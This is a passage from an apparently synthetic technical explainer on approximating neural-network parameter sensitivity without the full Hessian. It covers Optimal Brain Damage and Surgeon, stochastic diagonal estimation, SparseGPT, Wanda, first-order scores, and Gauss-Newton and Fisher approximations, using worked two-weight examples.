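# Estimating parameter sensitivity in neural networks without computing the full Hessian

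## What parameter sensitivity is and why the full Hessian cannot be computed

A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input into an output. Parameter sensitivity is how much the network's error rises when one weight changes, or when several change together. Engineers estimate it to decide which weights they can delete or store at lower precision, and researchers who study language models use it to look for the weights behind a particular ability or a memorized passage. In 1989, *Optimal Brain Damage*, by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, used second derivatives to choose which of about 2,600 weights to delete from a network that read handwritten digits. Language models now have billions of weights, too many to compute sensitivity exactly from second derivatives, so every method in use approximates it.

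### The loss and its derivatives

The loss measures a network's error on a dataset. For each example, a formula compares the network's output with the right answer and returns a number, and the loss is the sum or average of these numbers over the dataset (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025, *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*). For a language model, the loss is usually the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the next word or word fragment. $L(\theta)$ denotes the loss, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights.

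The gradient $g$ has one entry per weight: the slope of the loss as that weight moves and the others stay put. The Hessian $H$ has one entry for every pair of weights. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the slope for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves. The diagonal entries $H_{ii}$ concern each weight alone, and the rest describe interactions. Together, gradient and Hessian predict what a small change $\delta$ in the weights does to the loss:

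$$L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta) = \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j + O(\|\delta\|^3)$$

This is the second-order Taylor expansion. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) derives it in this form, assuming the loss has three continuous derivatives near the current weights. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the size of the change $\delta$, so halving $\delta$ divides the remainder by roughly eight but the Hessian term by only four.

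### When the gradient term matters

If training reaches a local minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero. The gradient term then vanishes, and the Hessian term alone estimates how much changing the weights would raise the loss. Le Cun and colleagues assumed that training had reached such a minimum, and much later work on deleting weights makes the same assumption.

Large models rarely sit at such a point. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023), a method for shrinking language models, starts from a zero gradient but then adds first-order corrections between rounds of deletion, because in practice the term may not vanish. *Beyond Size* (2023) reworks the classical deletion formula with the gradient left in. The choice of data can also break the assumption, since a minimum on the training data need not be a minimum on anything else. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation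 Model Scale*, probed OpenAI's open-weight model of 120 billion parameters on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and found directions along which the loss curves sharply downward. A minimum has none. (They treat the result as only indicative, because they did not know what the model had trained on.)

For some parameter changes, the gradient term accounts for nearly all of the effect, so it can't be dropped. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), a paper on making models forget chosen data, considers a single small gradient step on one example. The ratio of the curvature term to the gradient term is then at most half the step size times the largest curvature. This ratio is under 1% if the step is small enough and curvatures are below 200, a figure the paper takes from earlier measurements on standard datasets such as the CIFAR-10 images.

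### The size of the matrix

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with $(7\times10^9)^2$, or about $4.9\times10^{19}$, entries. At four bytes each, they take up roughly 196 exabytes. The matrix is symmetric, so only half of it needs to be stored, but 98 exabytes is still impractical. Le Cun and colleagues called the 6.5 million entries of their network's Hessian "enormous". That matrix would now fit on a laptop, but the number of entries grows with the square of the number of weights, so a model ten times larger needs a hundred times the storage.

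Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the loss each time is also impractical. For a model with 7 billion weights, this takes 7 billion passes over the dataset, and testing pairs of weights would take many more.

The product of the Hessian with one chosen vector $v$ can be computed without storing the matrix. The weights are moved a little way along $v$ and then the other way, and the difference between the gradients at those two points is divided by the distance between them. This takes about two gradient evaluations, and Granziol and Juarev used it to reach 120 billion parameters. Recovering the whole Hessian this way would take one product per weight. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, computed 1,200 such products per probe on a language model of 150 million parameters, and the vectors they had to keep took up around 750 gigabytes across 16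 GPUs. Probes like these measure curvature exactly along a few directions and give a good picture of its overall distribution, but they don't give a score for every weight.

### Single weights and directions

A direction in weight space is a recipe for changing many weights at once in fixed proportions. Two weights are enough to show why it matters. Suppose a network has reached a minimum at $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 2$, where its Hessian is

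$$H=\begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix}$$

Moving either weight by one unit, with the other fixed, raises the loss by half of 5, which is 2.5. If both weights increase equally, over the same total distance of one unit, the loss rises by 4.5. If one increases as the other decreases by the same amount, again over a total distance of one unit, the loss rises by only 0.5. The loss surface is a narrow valley that runs diagonally between the two weight axes, so the loss is sensitive to each weight on its own but much less sensitive to one combination of them.

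The diagonals of this picture are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the directions $u$ for which $Hu=\lambda u$. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature along that direction (here 9 and 1). A network with $n$ weights has $n$ eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Along them the interactions disappear, and the Hessian term becomes $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \lambda_k (u_k\cdot\delta)^2$, a sum with one term for each eigenvector. A negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downward along its eigenvector.

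The valleys are tilted in real networks too. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork reported with some surprise that the Hessian was strongly non-diagonal in every problem they had tried, though their networks were tiny by present standards. In the language model that Meterez and colleagues studied, there were about as many highly curved directions as vocabulary entries. These directions lay largely in the final layer, which converts internal states into words, at least in the runs with small and medium batches of training data. The remaining directions were spread across all types of layer, roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each.

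The same measurements also describe the gradient that remains at the end of training. For a quadratic loss, the squared gradient along an eigenvector, divided by twice its eigenvalue, is the loss that training could still remove in that direction. Over the range the probes could resolve, this quantity declined so slowly from the most curved directions to the least that no small group of directions held most of it. Treating a handful of directions separately therefore can't fix the zero-gradient assumption.

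### Three meanings of "important"

An importance score is a number that estimates how much the loss depends on a particular weight. This dependence can be defined in three ways, which give different results for the two-weight network.

At a minimum of the loss, shifting weight $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}H_{ii}\varepsilon^2$, where $H$ is the Hessian. Two weights with the same diagonal entry are therefore equally sensitive by this measure.

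Setting weight $i$ to zero is a change of size $w_i$, so the predicted increase in loss is $\frac{1}{2}H_{ii}w_i^2$, or 2.5 for the first weight and 10 for the second. The second weight is four times as important by this measure only because it is twice as large. If the gradient is not zero, the prediction also includes the term $-g_iw_i$.

What does deletion cost if the other weights may adjust? Hassibi and Stork solved for the best adjustment and got

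$$\frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

for the deletion of weight $q$, where $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian. The costs fall to 0.9 and 3.6. When the first weight goes to zero, the second rises from 2 to 2.8 and takes over most of its work.

With only two weights, the scores with and without adjustment always put the weights in the same order, but with more weights the orders can differ. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network on XOR (answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on) and compared three rules for deleting one weight. Their rule chose a weight whose removal, after adjustment, left the error at zero. The other two rules, deleting the smallest weight and deleting the one with the lowest unadjusted score, each left a network that could not solve the problem even after retraining. From other starting points, these two rules sometimes chose correctly.

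The right score depends on the purpose. For making a model smaller, the relevant score is the increase in loss after adjusting the other weights. That score is probably wrong for finding which weights the current model relies on, because a weight with a near-duplicate elsewhere will score low even if the network uses it constantly.

Because weights interact, adding their individual scores also doesn't give the effect of deleting them together. Deleting both weights in the example raises the loss by 20.5, while the increases from deleting each one separately sum to 12.5. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) tries to keep these cross terms by including in each weight's score its interactions with every other weight that changes. The adjusted formula has a related limit. It holds for only one deletion at a time, and the Hessian must be recomputed after each, as the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning*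 (2021) explains.

### Predicted and measured loss

The Taylor expansion of the loss is accurate near the current weights, but deleting a weight sets it to zero, which may be far from its current value. The predicted rise in loss may therefore be wrong, and confirming it requires making the change and measuring the loss.

Le Cun and colleagues compared the true loss with predictions that ignored interactions between weights. The predictions matched the loss until the researchers had deleted about 800 weights, some 30% of the network. They attributed the later divergence to interactions, which matter more as more weights are deleted, and to terms beyond the quadratic, which matter more once larger weights are deleted.

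The most careful test of the expansion for language models examined training, not deletion. Meterez and colleagues saved their model at every tenth of its training, replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation around each saved point, and trained on that for another tenth. Their approximation used only the part of the Hessian that remains if the network is treated as linear in its weights. They then measured how long the resulting fall in true loss stayed within 10% of what ordinary training achieved. At a medium batch size, the match from the halfway point failed immediately, while the match lasted for 5.2% of the total training budget from the 80% point and 8.4% from the 90% point. These results are encouraging for modest changes to finished models, but they don't show that the approximation remains accurate when half the weights in a layer are set to zero.

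Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, address that question more directly. In four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, they rounded the weights of chosen layers to four bits, or zeroed half of them, and measured the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Perplexity broadly rose most when they altered the types of layer with high estimated curvature. Altering strongly coupled layers together raised it by more than the sum of their separate effects, as the two-weight example would suggest. The ranking depended somewhat on how the weights were altered. In one model, OLMo2-1B, the two most sensitive types of layer swapped places between rounding and zeroing, though Yusupov and colleagues suspect that dividing by layer size explains it.

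### Sensitivity to which data?

The loss depends on the dataset, so the gradient, the Hessian and every score computed from them do too. A weight may score near zero on English prose and high on arithmetic, so any claim that it is important must specify the data. Studies of a single capability therefore often compute scores on both a target set, which represents the capability, and a reference set, which represents everything else the model should do.

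The Hessian depends on the data even at the level of single examples. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) assumes in one derivation that the Hessian of each data point shares eigenvectors with the Hessian of the whole dataset, but notes that this is unlikely to be true. The amount of data seems to matter much less than the kind. Granziol and Juarev used 30 times more text from a small model's own training distribution and saw no meaningful change in the Hessian's eigenvalues, and Meterez and colleagues found the same between 10 million and 100 million tokens. However, both results concern the overall spread of curvature, and scores for individual weights could be noisier.

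### What the approximations keep

The practical methods differ in how much of the Hessian they keep. The figures below are for one layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix.

| What the method keeps | Numbers to store | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| One number per weight | 16.8 million | All interactions between weights |
| One block per layer | 281 trillion | Interactions between layers |
| Two small factors per layer | 33.6 million | Interactions between layers, and any pattern within the layer that two factors cannot express |

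A full block for this one layer would take over a petabyte, so K-FAC, the best-known two-factor method, approximates the block instead. Discarding the interactions between layers can also cause large errors. Granziol and Juarev applied a random change to all 28 layers of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared the true Hessian product with the product computed from separate blocks. The average relative error was 0.94, meaning the error was nearly as large as the true product. A random change to every layer is a harsh test, though, and using the exact block causes no error when the change is confined to one layer.

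As Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Hessians Matter*, most of these methods also replace the Hessian with a related matrix before reducing it to a smaller format. The replacement, commonly the Fisher information, has no negative curvature and is easier to estimate, but using it adds error beyond what the smaller format introduces.

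## Estimating the diagonal of the Hessian

The diagonal is the smallest useful summary of the Hessian, with one curvature value per weight. Using only the diagonal sets all interactions between weights to zero. Optimal Brain Damage (Le Cun et al., 1989) scores weights using this approximation. Several scores that engineers now use to prune language models (delete their least important weights) are variants of that method.

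### Optimal Brain Damage

Besides a zero gradient, the method assumes that the loss is nearly quadratic around the trained weights and that deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion costs alone. Only the diagonal terms of the second-order expansion then remain, and setting weight $i$ to zero gives the score

$$s_i=\frac{1}{2}H_{ii}w_i^2$$

To find $H_{ii}$, Le Cun and colleagues passed second derivatives backwards through the network, much as back-propagation does with first derivatives. Suppose unit $i$ adds up its weighted inputs to get a total $a_i=\sum_j w_{ij}x_j$. For a single example, the chain rule gives

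$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_{ij}^2}=x_j^2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a_i^2}$$

The curvature of the loss with respect to a weight is the square of the signal entering that weight, times the curvature of the loss with respect to the total input of the unit it feeds. The second factor is calculated from the layer above, ignoring cross terms between units in the same layer. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as a gradient.

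On the digit-reading network, deleting weights in order of this score raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first. With retraining, Le Cun and colleagues removed about 1,500 of the 2,578 weights with almost no change in training or test loss. But retraining compensates for deleting the wrong weights, so this result is weaker evidence for the score than the test without retraining, where the predicted loss matched the actual loss until about 30% of the weights were gone.

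They also plotted the scores of an earlier network with 10,000 weights and found that large groups of weights could be removed. Removing the second-to-last layer halved the number of weights. The squared error on the training set rose tenfold, but the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits, so a score that predicts the loss well can still be a poor guide to how well a network classifies.

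### Two weights that interact

Consider a network of two weights at a minimum of the loss, where

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1.9\\ 1.9 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

If the weights are 1 and −1, each has a score of 1, so the diagonal estimate of the loss increase from deleting both is 2. The full quadratic form gives $\frac{1}{2}(2-3.8+2)=0.1$, a twentieth of that estimate, because the two weights' effects almost cancel. If the weights are both 1, the diagonal estimate is still 2, but the full quadratic form gives 3.9, almost twice as much.

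In *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, Pearlmutter (1993) saw no reason to believe that the diagonal approximation is good in general, and supposed that the diagonal becomes less dominant as networks grow. This is plausible from the number of entries alone, since the Hessian of a network with $n$ weights has $n$ diagonal entries and $n^2-n$ others, so even tiny interactions can add up to more than the diagonal.

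### Hessian-vector products and random probes

The backward pass for second derivatives needs its own formulas for every type of layer, and in many software frameworks an efficient version is hard to write. The product of the Hessian with a vector is much easier to get. The difference of gradients described earlier only approximates it, because a step that is too small loses digits to rounding and one that is too large adds error. Pearlmutter avoided the step altogether by differentiating the gradient calculation itself:

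$$Hv=\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\nabla L(\theta+rv)\Big|_{r=0}$$

An equivalent method differentiates twice. The first pass computes the gradient $g$. The dot product of $g$ with the fixed vector $v$ is a single number, and differentiating it with respect to weight $i$ gives $\sum_j H_{ij}v_j$, which is entry $i$ of $Hv$. The result is exact up to rounding error. Computing $Hv$ this way takes about as much computation as another gradient, and the memory required grows linearly with the number of weights.

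A vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere picks out column $i$ of the Hessian, including $H_{ii}$. Finding the whole diagonal this way takes $n$ products. Random probes give a rough estimate of all the entries at once. Each entry of $v$ is +1 or −1, chosen by a coin flip, and multiplying $v$ by $Hv$ entry by entry gives

$$v_i(Hv)_i=H_{ii}+\sum_{j\neq i}H_{ij}v_iv_j$$

because $v_i^2=1$. Each product $v_iv_j$ is as likely to be +1 as −1, so the unwanted terms average to zero over many probes. How many? Baston and Nakatsukasa (2022), in *Stochastic diagonal estimation*, show that the variance of a single probe is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries in the row, and averaging $s$ probes divides it by $s$:

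$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{s}\sum_{j\neq i}H_{ij}^2$$

In the two-weight network, a probe returns 3.9 for both diagonal entries when its two signs agree and 0.1 when they differ. It never returns the true value of 2. The variance is $1.9^2=3.61$, so reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true value takes about 90 probes. (Two ordinary products would recover this small matrix exactly.)

The formula includes the interactions between weights but not the number of weights. Dharangutte and Musco (2022), in *A Tight Analysis of Hutchinson's Diagonal Estimator*, prove that the same holds for the whole diagonal. The expected squared error, summed over all diagonal entries, equals the sum of all squared off-diagonal entries divided by the number of probes. Their high-probability bound doesn't depend on the size of the matrix either.

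In a large network, however, a weight can interact with many others. If a weight with curvature 1 interacts with a million others at a strength of 0.01 each, the squared interactions sum to 100, so the typical error of one probe is 10, or ten times the curvature. Reducing the typical error to 10% of the curvature requires averaging 10,000 probes.

The relative error is worst for weights that have little curvature of their own but are strongly coupled to others. Baston and Nakatsukasa's guarantee makes this explicit. To land within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to use

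$$s>\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}H_{ij}^2}{H_{ii}^2}$$

probes, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. This is awkward for pruning, which selects weights from the bottom of the ranking. A weight with curvature 0.01 can interact with a weight of curvature 100 at a strength of up to 1, even if no direction in weight space curves downward. One probe would then be off by 100 times the true value.

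Sampling the data adds further noise. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) describes an implementation of Optimal Brain Damage that ran ten probes on each of 1,000 small batches of images, because fewer batches did not give a close estimate. Repeating those 10,000 products after every round of deletion was too computationally demanding, so the researchers computed the diagonal once in advance and used a less demanding procedure from then on.

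Baston and Nakatsukasa propose a better estimator, Diag++, for which the number of products grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, though its guarantee covers only matrices without negative eigenvalues. *Estimating the Hessian by Back-propagating Curvature* (2012) reports that another technique, curvature propagation, gives very accurate estimates with relatively little computation. Most work on large models instead substitutes average squared gradients for the diagonal. Even an exact diagonal would give the wrong answer of 2 in the two-weight network.

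### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Deleting only the first weight in that network raises the loss by 1, which the diagonal predicts correctly because no other weight changes. If the second weight can adjust, the increase falls to 0.0975, which is the score that Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon assigns to the first weight.

The derivation is a constrained minimization. Among all changes $\delta$ that set weight $q$ to zero, the method looks for the one that minimizes $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$. A Lagrange multiplier for the constraint $\delta_q=-w_q$ gives

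$$\delta=-\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q$$

where $e_q$ has a 1 in position $q$ and zeros elsewhere. Putting this change back into the quadratic form gives the adjusted cost stated earlier, $w_q^2/(2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq})$. In the example, the determinant of $H$ is 0.39, so $[H^{-1}]_{11}=2/0.39\approx5.13$ and the cost is $1/(2\times5.13)=0.0975$.

Deleting the first weight raises the loss by the same amount whether the second weight started at −1 or at 1, and in both cases the second weight increases by 0.95. From −1 it moves to −0.05, and deleting it then raises the loss by another 0.0025. From 1 it moves to 1.95, because it now provides the contribution of both weights, and deleting it raises the loss by another 3.8025. The total increases, 0.1 and 3.9, match those found earlier for deleting both weights together. Deleting weights one at a time therefore accounts for interactions correctly,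 provided that the remaining weights and their scores are updated after each deletion.

A block version of the score gives the joint cost in one step. *S³* (2026), a framework for pruning weights in groups, defines it for block $j$ with weights $w_j$ as

$$S_j=\frac{1}{2}\,w_j^{\top}\left([H^{-1}]_{jj}\right)^{-1}w_j$$

where $[H^{-1}]_{jj}$ is the part of the inverse Hessian that belongs to the block. If the block contains both weights of the example, the expression reduces to $\frac{1}{2}w^{\top}Hw$, which is 0.1 or 3.9. The corresponding block score from Optimal Brain Damage adds up the separate scores and gives 2 for both.

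On the MONK's problems, three small logic benchmarks, Hassibi and Stork cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with the same accuracy and no retraining. They also reduced a network that converts text to speech sounds from 5,546 weights to 1,560, with some retraining between rounds, and its test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701. They built the inverse Hessian by adding one training example at a time, which avoided inverting a large matrix directly. But the inverse has as many entries as the Hessian, so it is too large to store for a network with billions of weights.

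Pearlmutter warned that inverting only the diagonal of the Hessian is known to approximate the diagonal of the inverse poorly. In the example, inverting the diagonal entry gives 0.5, but the corresponding entry of the full inverse is 5.13.

### SparseGPT and GPTQ

Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, made the adjusted score practical for large language models by changing the loss. Their method prunes one layer at a time and tries to preserve that layer's outputs on a sample of text, called calibration data. If $W$ is the layer's weight matrix and the columns of $X$ are its inputs, the quantity to minimize is

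$$\|WX-\widehat{W}X\|^2$$

where $\widehat{W}$ is the pruned matrix. Changing one row of $W$ by $\delta$ changes this error by $\delta^{\top}XX^{\top}\delta$, so the Hessian for the row is $2XX^{\top}$, or just $XX^{\top}$ if the constant is left out. It depends only on the second moments of the inputs, meaning the average square of each input and the average product of each pair. The labels and the gradient of the model's loss play no part.

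The layer error is exactly quadratic and is zero at the current weights, so two of the three assumptions behind Optimal Brain Damage hold without approximation. All rows of the weight matrix have the same Hessian because they receive the same inputs. A 4,096 by 4,096 layer therefore needs only one Hessian of 16.8 million entries, as many as the layer has weights. The two-weight Hessian is an example for one output with two inputs, whose squares each average 1 and whose product averages 0.95. One weight can take over from the other because the two inputs are nearly identical.

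Once different weights are deleted from different rows, each row needs its own inverse Hessian for the weights it has kept. Solving every row separately takes time that grows with the fourth power of the layer's width. Frantar and Alistarh instead process the columns from left to right. After each column, one elimination step produces an inverse for the remaining columns that every row can use. The method updates only the weights to the right of a deleted weight, so it compensates less fully for the deletion, but the time grows with the third power of the width. It chooses which weights to delete in blocks of 128 columns, using the adjusted score, so that later choices reflect earlier updates.

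SparseGPT pruned OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, the largest openly available language models of the time, in under 4.5 hours each on a single GPU. It could remove up to 60% of their weights with little increase in perplexity. Deleting the smallest weights from OPT-175B preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and made the model unusable beyond 30%.

GPTQ applies the same layer-wise Hessian to quantization, the rounding of weights to a few bits. Rounding a weight moves it by a known amount, so the update formula still works with the rounding error in place of $w_q$. GPTQ rounds one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns after each. Pruning and rounding both fix a weight at a new value and adjust others to compensate, so SparseGPT can do both in a single pass.

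The layer-wise score accurately measures the error in a layer's output, but it doesn't measure how much the model's loss will rise, because it leaves out everything that happens after that layer. An error in an output that later layers don't use counts as much as an equal error in an output that the answer depends on. Yusupov and colleagues object that such methods treat each layer independently even though compression errors spread and interact across layers.

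### Wanda

Wanda removes the interactions from the layer-wise problem as well. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, score the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ as

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares of input $j$ over all the calibration text. They derive it from SparseGPT's score, $W_{ij}^2/[(XX^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}]_{jj}$, in which $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Setting $\lambda$ to zero and keeping only the diagonal of $XX^{\top}$ turns the denominator into $1/\|X_j\|_2^2$. The score becomes $W_{ij}^2\|X_j\|_2^2$, the square of Wanda's. This is the very substitution that Pearlmutter warned about, so Wanda should overstate the cost of deleting weights whose inputs have near-copies. In the two-weight network it treats each deletion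 as costing 1, where the adjusted cost is 0.0975.

If the other weights stay fixed, though, the correct value is 1. Wanda does not adjust the remaining weights, and for methods that don't, the unadjusted score is appropriate, at least when a single weight is deleted.

In the chain-rule formula for Optimal Brain Damage, a weight's curvature is the squared input times $\partial^2L/\partial a_i^2$, the curvature of the loss with respect to the output. Wanda keeps the squared input but omits the second factor. It then compares weights only with others that feed the same output, and deletes the same share from each output. If the omitted factor varied little from example to example, it would be nearly the same for all the weights feeding an output and would not affect their order. This may partly explain why Sun and colleagues got consistently better language models by comparing weights within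 each output than across a whole layer. They saw no such pattern in image classifiers, though the same reasoning should apply there.

The input norm is particularly useful in language models, where a few internal features grow to about 100 times the typical size once a model reaches roughly 6 billion parameters. A small weight attached to one of these features can matter more than a large weight elsewhere. Sun and colleagues tested the scores on the LLaMA models with 128 sequences of calibration text and no retraining, and measured average accuracy on seven tasks:

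| Method | LLaMA-7B, half the weights deleted | LLaMA-65B, half deleted | LLaMA-7B, two deleted in every four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 59.99 | 66.97 | 59.99 |
| Smallest weights | 46.94 | 62.74 | 44.73 |
| SparseGPT | 54.94 | 66.30 | 50.60 |
| Wanda | 54.21 | 66.67 | 48.53 |

When pruning removes half the weights in no fixed pattern, including input sizes in the score recovers more than half of the accuracy that pruning by weight size alone loses in the smaller model, and nearly all of it in the larger one. Under the stricter pattern, which removes two weights from every group of four, it recovers only about a quarter. Wanda's score can be 300 times faster to compute than SparseGPT's. On the 7-billion-parameter model, SparseGPT beats Wanda by less than a point without the pattern and by about two points with it. SparseGPT both accounts for interactions between weights in its score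 and updates the remaining weights, so these results can't show which of the two causes the difference.

### First-order scores

All the scores so far drop the gradient term. Other scores keep it and drop the curvature term, so the predicted effect of deleting weight $i$ is $-g_iw_i$. SNIP, which prunes a network before training, ranks weights by the absolute value of this product. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) presents the first- and second-order scores as truncations of the same Taylor expansion.

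The gradient term is larger than the curvature term when $|g_i|>\frac{1}{2}H_{ii}|w_i|$. It therefore tends to dominate for small weights, for untrained networks, and for data unlike the training set. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero, so every first-order score is zero and any ranking from a finite sample is noise.

The two scores can easily rank weights in opposite orders. Suppose both weights still have a curvature of 2, but the first has size 1 and gradient 0.01, and the second has size 0.1 and gradient 1. The first-order scores are 0.01 and 0.1, while the second-order scores are 1 and 0.01. With both the first-order and second-order terms included, deleting the first weight raises the loss by 0.99 and deleting the second lowers it by 0.09. The second-order score ranks the weights correctly here. Pruning by the first-order score would favor keeping the second weight,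 because taking the absolute value discards the sign that shows deleting it lowers the loss.

*Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) includes both terms in the predicted change and takes its absolute value. Using the absolute value makes more sense if the aim is to keep the model's behavior unchanged than if the aim is a low loss. For language models, *Wanda++* (2025) builds on earlier evidence that gradients add useful information to Wanda's score, and includes gradients taken over one region of the network at a time.

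### A 2026 comparison on a language model

*Less is MoE* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares four importance scores on Qwen1.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each word fragment to a few of them. The four scores were average squared gradients, how often the router chose an expert, how much weight it gave the expert, and the size of the expert's weights. For each score, the researchers deleted half the experts, using the same procedure and the same 128 training examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Squared gradients gave the best results on all the tasks tested, but every method that removed whole experts did badly on mathematics and programming.

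They then applied the squared-gradient score to each of the roughly 1.35 million hidden units inside the experts. The table shows accuracy in percent after different deletions. BBH is a set of reasoning tasks, and MATH is a set of harder mathematics problems.

| Units deleted | Knowledge | Code | BBH | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 28.6 | 30.7 | 13.0 | 35.9 |
| The 12 with the highest scores | 56.7 | 10.7 | 23.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
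| Low-scoring on all eight tasks (4.01% of parameters) | 61.1 | 28.5 | 31.2 | 8.7 | 31.2 |
| High-scoring on all eight tasks (4.88% of parameters) | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The score clearly separates essential units from those the model hardly needs. He and colleagues describe the low-scoring units as redundant, which is a little generous, because deleting them reduced accuracy on MATH by a third.

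The comparison does not include Wanda, weight times gradient, or a diagonal computed from the Hessian, so we can't rank them against squared gradients. The score also leaves out the size of the weights. It estimates how much a small shift would increase the loss, but the experiment deletes the units.

The 12 highest-scoring units also had activations between 7 and 450 times the median. A hidden unit's activation is the input to the weights that follow it, so Wanda's score might well have identified the same units from a forward pass alone. Deleting them cut attention to the first position of the text by about 70% in the middle layers. Models rely on that attention to keep long outputs stable, and He and colleagues suggest that losing it is why multi-step answers collapsed while multiple-choice answers held up. The 12 units may therefore support long answers in general rather than arithmetic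 in particular. Telling which is true would require scores from a second dataset as well as from the arithmetic problems.

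## Using Fisher information in place of the Hessian

The squared gradients that He and colleagues used to rank hidden units estimate the diagonal of a matrix called the Fisher information. For classifiers and language models trained in the usual way, this matrix is the part of the Hessian that would remain if the network were linear in its weights. Computing it takes only first derivatives. But the most common shortcut uses labels from the dataset instead of the model's predictions, and its values can be very different from those of the Fisher information.

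### Splitting the Hessian

The loss on one example combines two functions: the network, which gives output scores $f(x,\theta)$ for an input $x$, and the formula that compares them with the label $y$. Differentiating twice with the chain rule, over $N$ examples, gives

$$H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n J_n^{\top}A_nJ_n+\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\sum_m r_{nm}\,\nabla^2 f_m(x_n,\theta)$$

Here $J_n$ holds the derivative of every score with respect to every weight, $A_n$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the scores, and $r_{nm}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to score $m$. The sum containing $A_n$ is the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, or GGN. It keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the scores and drops the other sum, the residual, which contains the curvature of the network.

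A network with two weights in sequence shows the difference. Let its output be $w_1w_2$, its target 0 and its loss half the squared error. At $w_1=w_2=1$,

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{GGN}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The Hessian has eigenvalues 3 and −1, and the GGN has 2 and 0. The GGN misses the downward curvature along one diagonal and underestimates the upward curvature along the other. If the target were 1, the error would be zero and the two matrices would be the same.

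The residual vanishes when the network fits every example so closely that the slopes $r_{nm}$ are zero, or when the scores are linear in the weights. It also averages out when, for each input, the labels occur as often as the model predicts, because the slopes then cancel. This cancellation is needed for language models because several words can follow most sentences, so even a perfect model would have large slopes on individual examples.

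*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the error without assuming any cancellation. If the curvature of each score is at most $\beta$ in magnitude in every direction, the GGN differs from the curvature of the average loss by at most $\beta$ times the average of $\sum_m|r_{nm}|$. For softmax cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, that sum is $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability on the correct label. If $p$ averages 0.9, the error is at most $0.2\beta$. Because $\beta$ may be large in a deep network, the bound mostly shows that the error shrinks as the fit improves.

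In a plain network of ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise, the Hessian and GGN agree for weights within one layer wherever both matrices exist. They can differ for pairs of weights in different layers, as the two-weight example shows, since a ReLU network can reproduce it. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, states that the two matrices coincide wherever both exist in ReLU networks, which is incorrect for these pairs. The diagonals agree, so the replacement doesn't affect scores for single weights in such networks. The diagonals can differ in language models, which also contain attention and normalization steps whose outputs are curved functions of their own weights.

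### Fisher information

Suppose the model gives label $y$ the probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$. The Fisher information is the average outer product of the gradients of the log-probability, with each label weighted by the model's own probability for it:

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x_n)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x_n)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x_n)^{\top}$$

Its diagonal entry for a weight is the average squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to that weight.

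The matrix describes how far the model's predictions move when its weights change. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the old probabilities to the new ones. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\delta}\big)=\frac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta+O(\|\delta\|^3)$$
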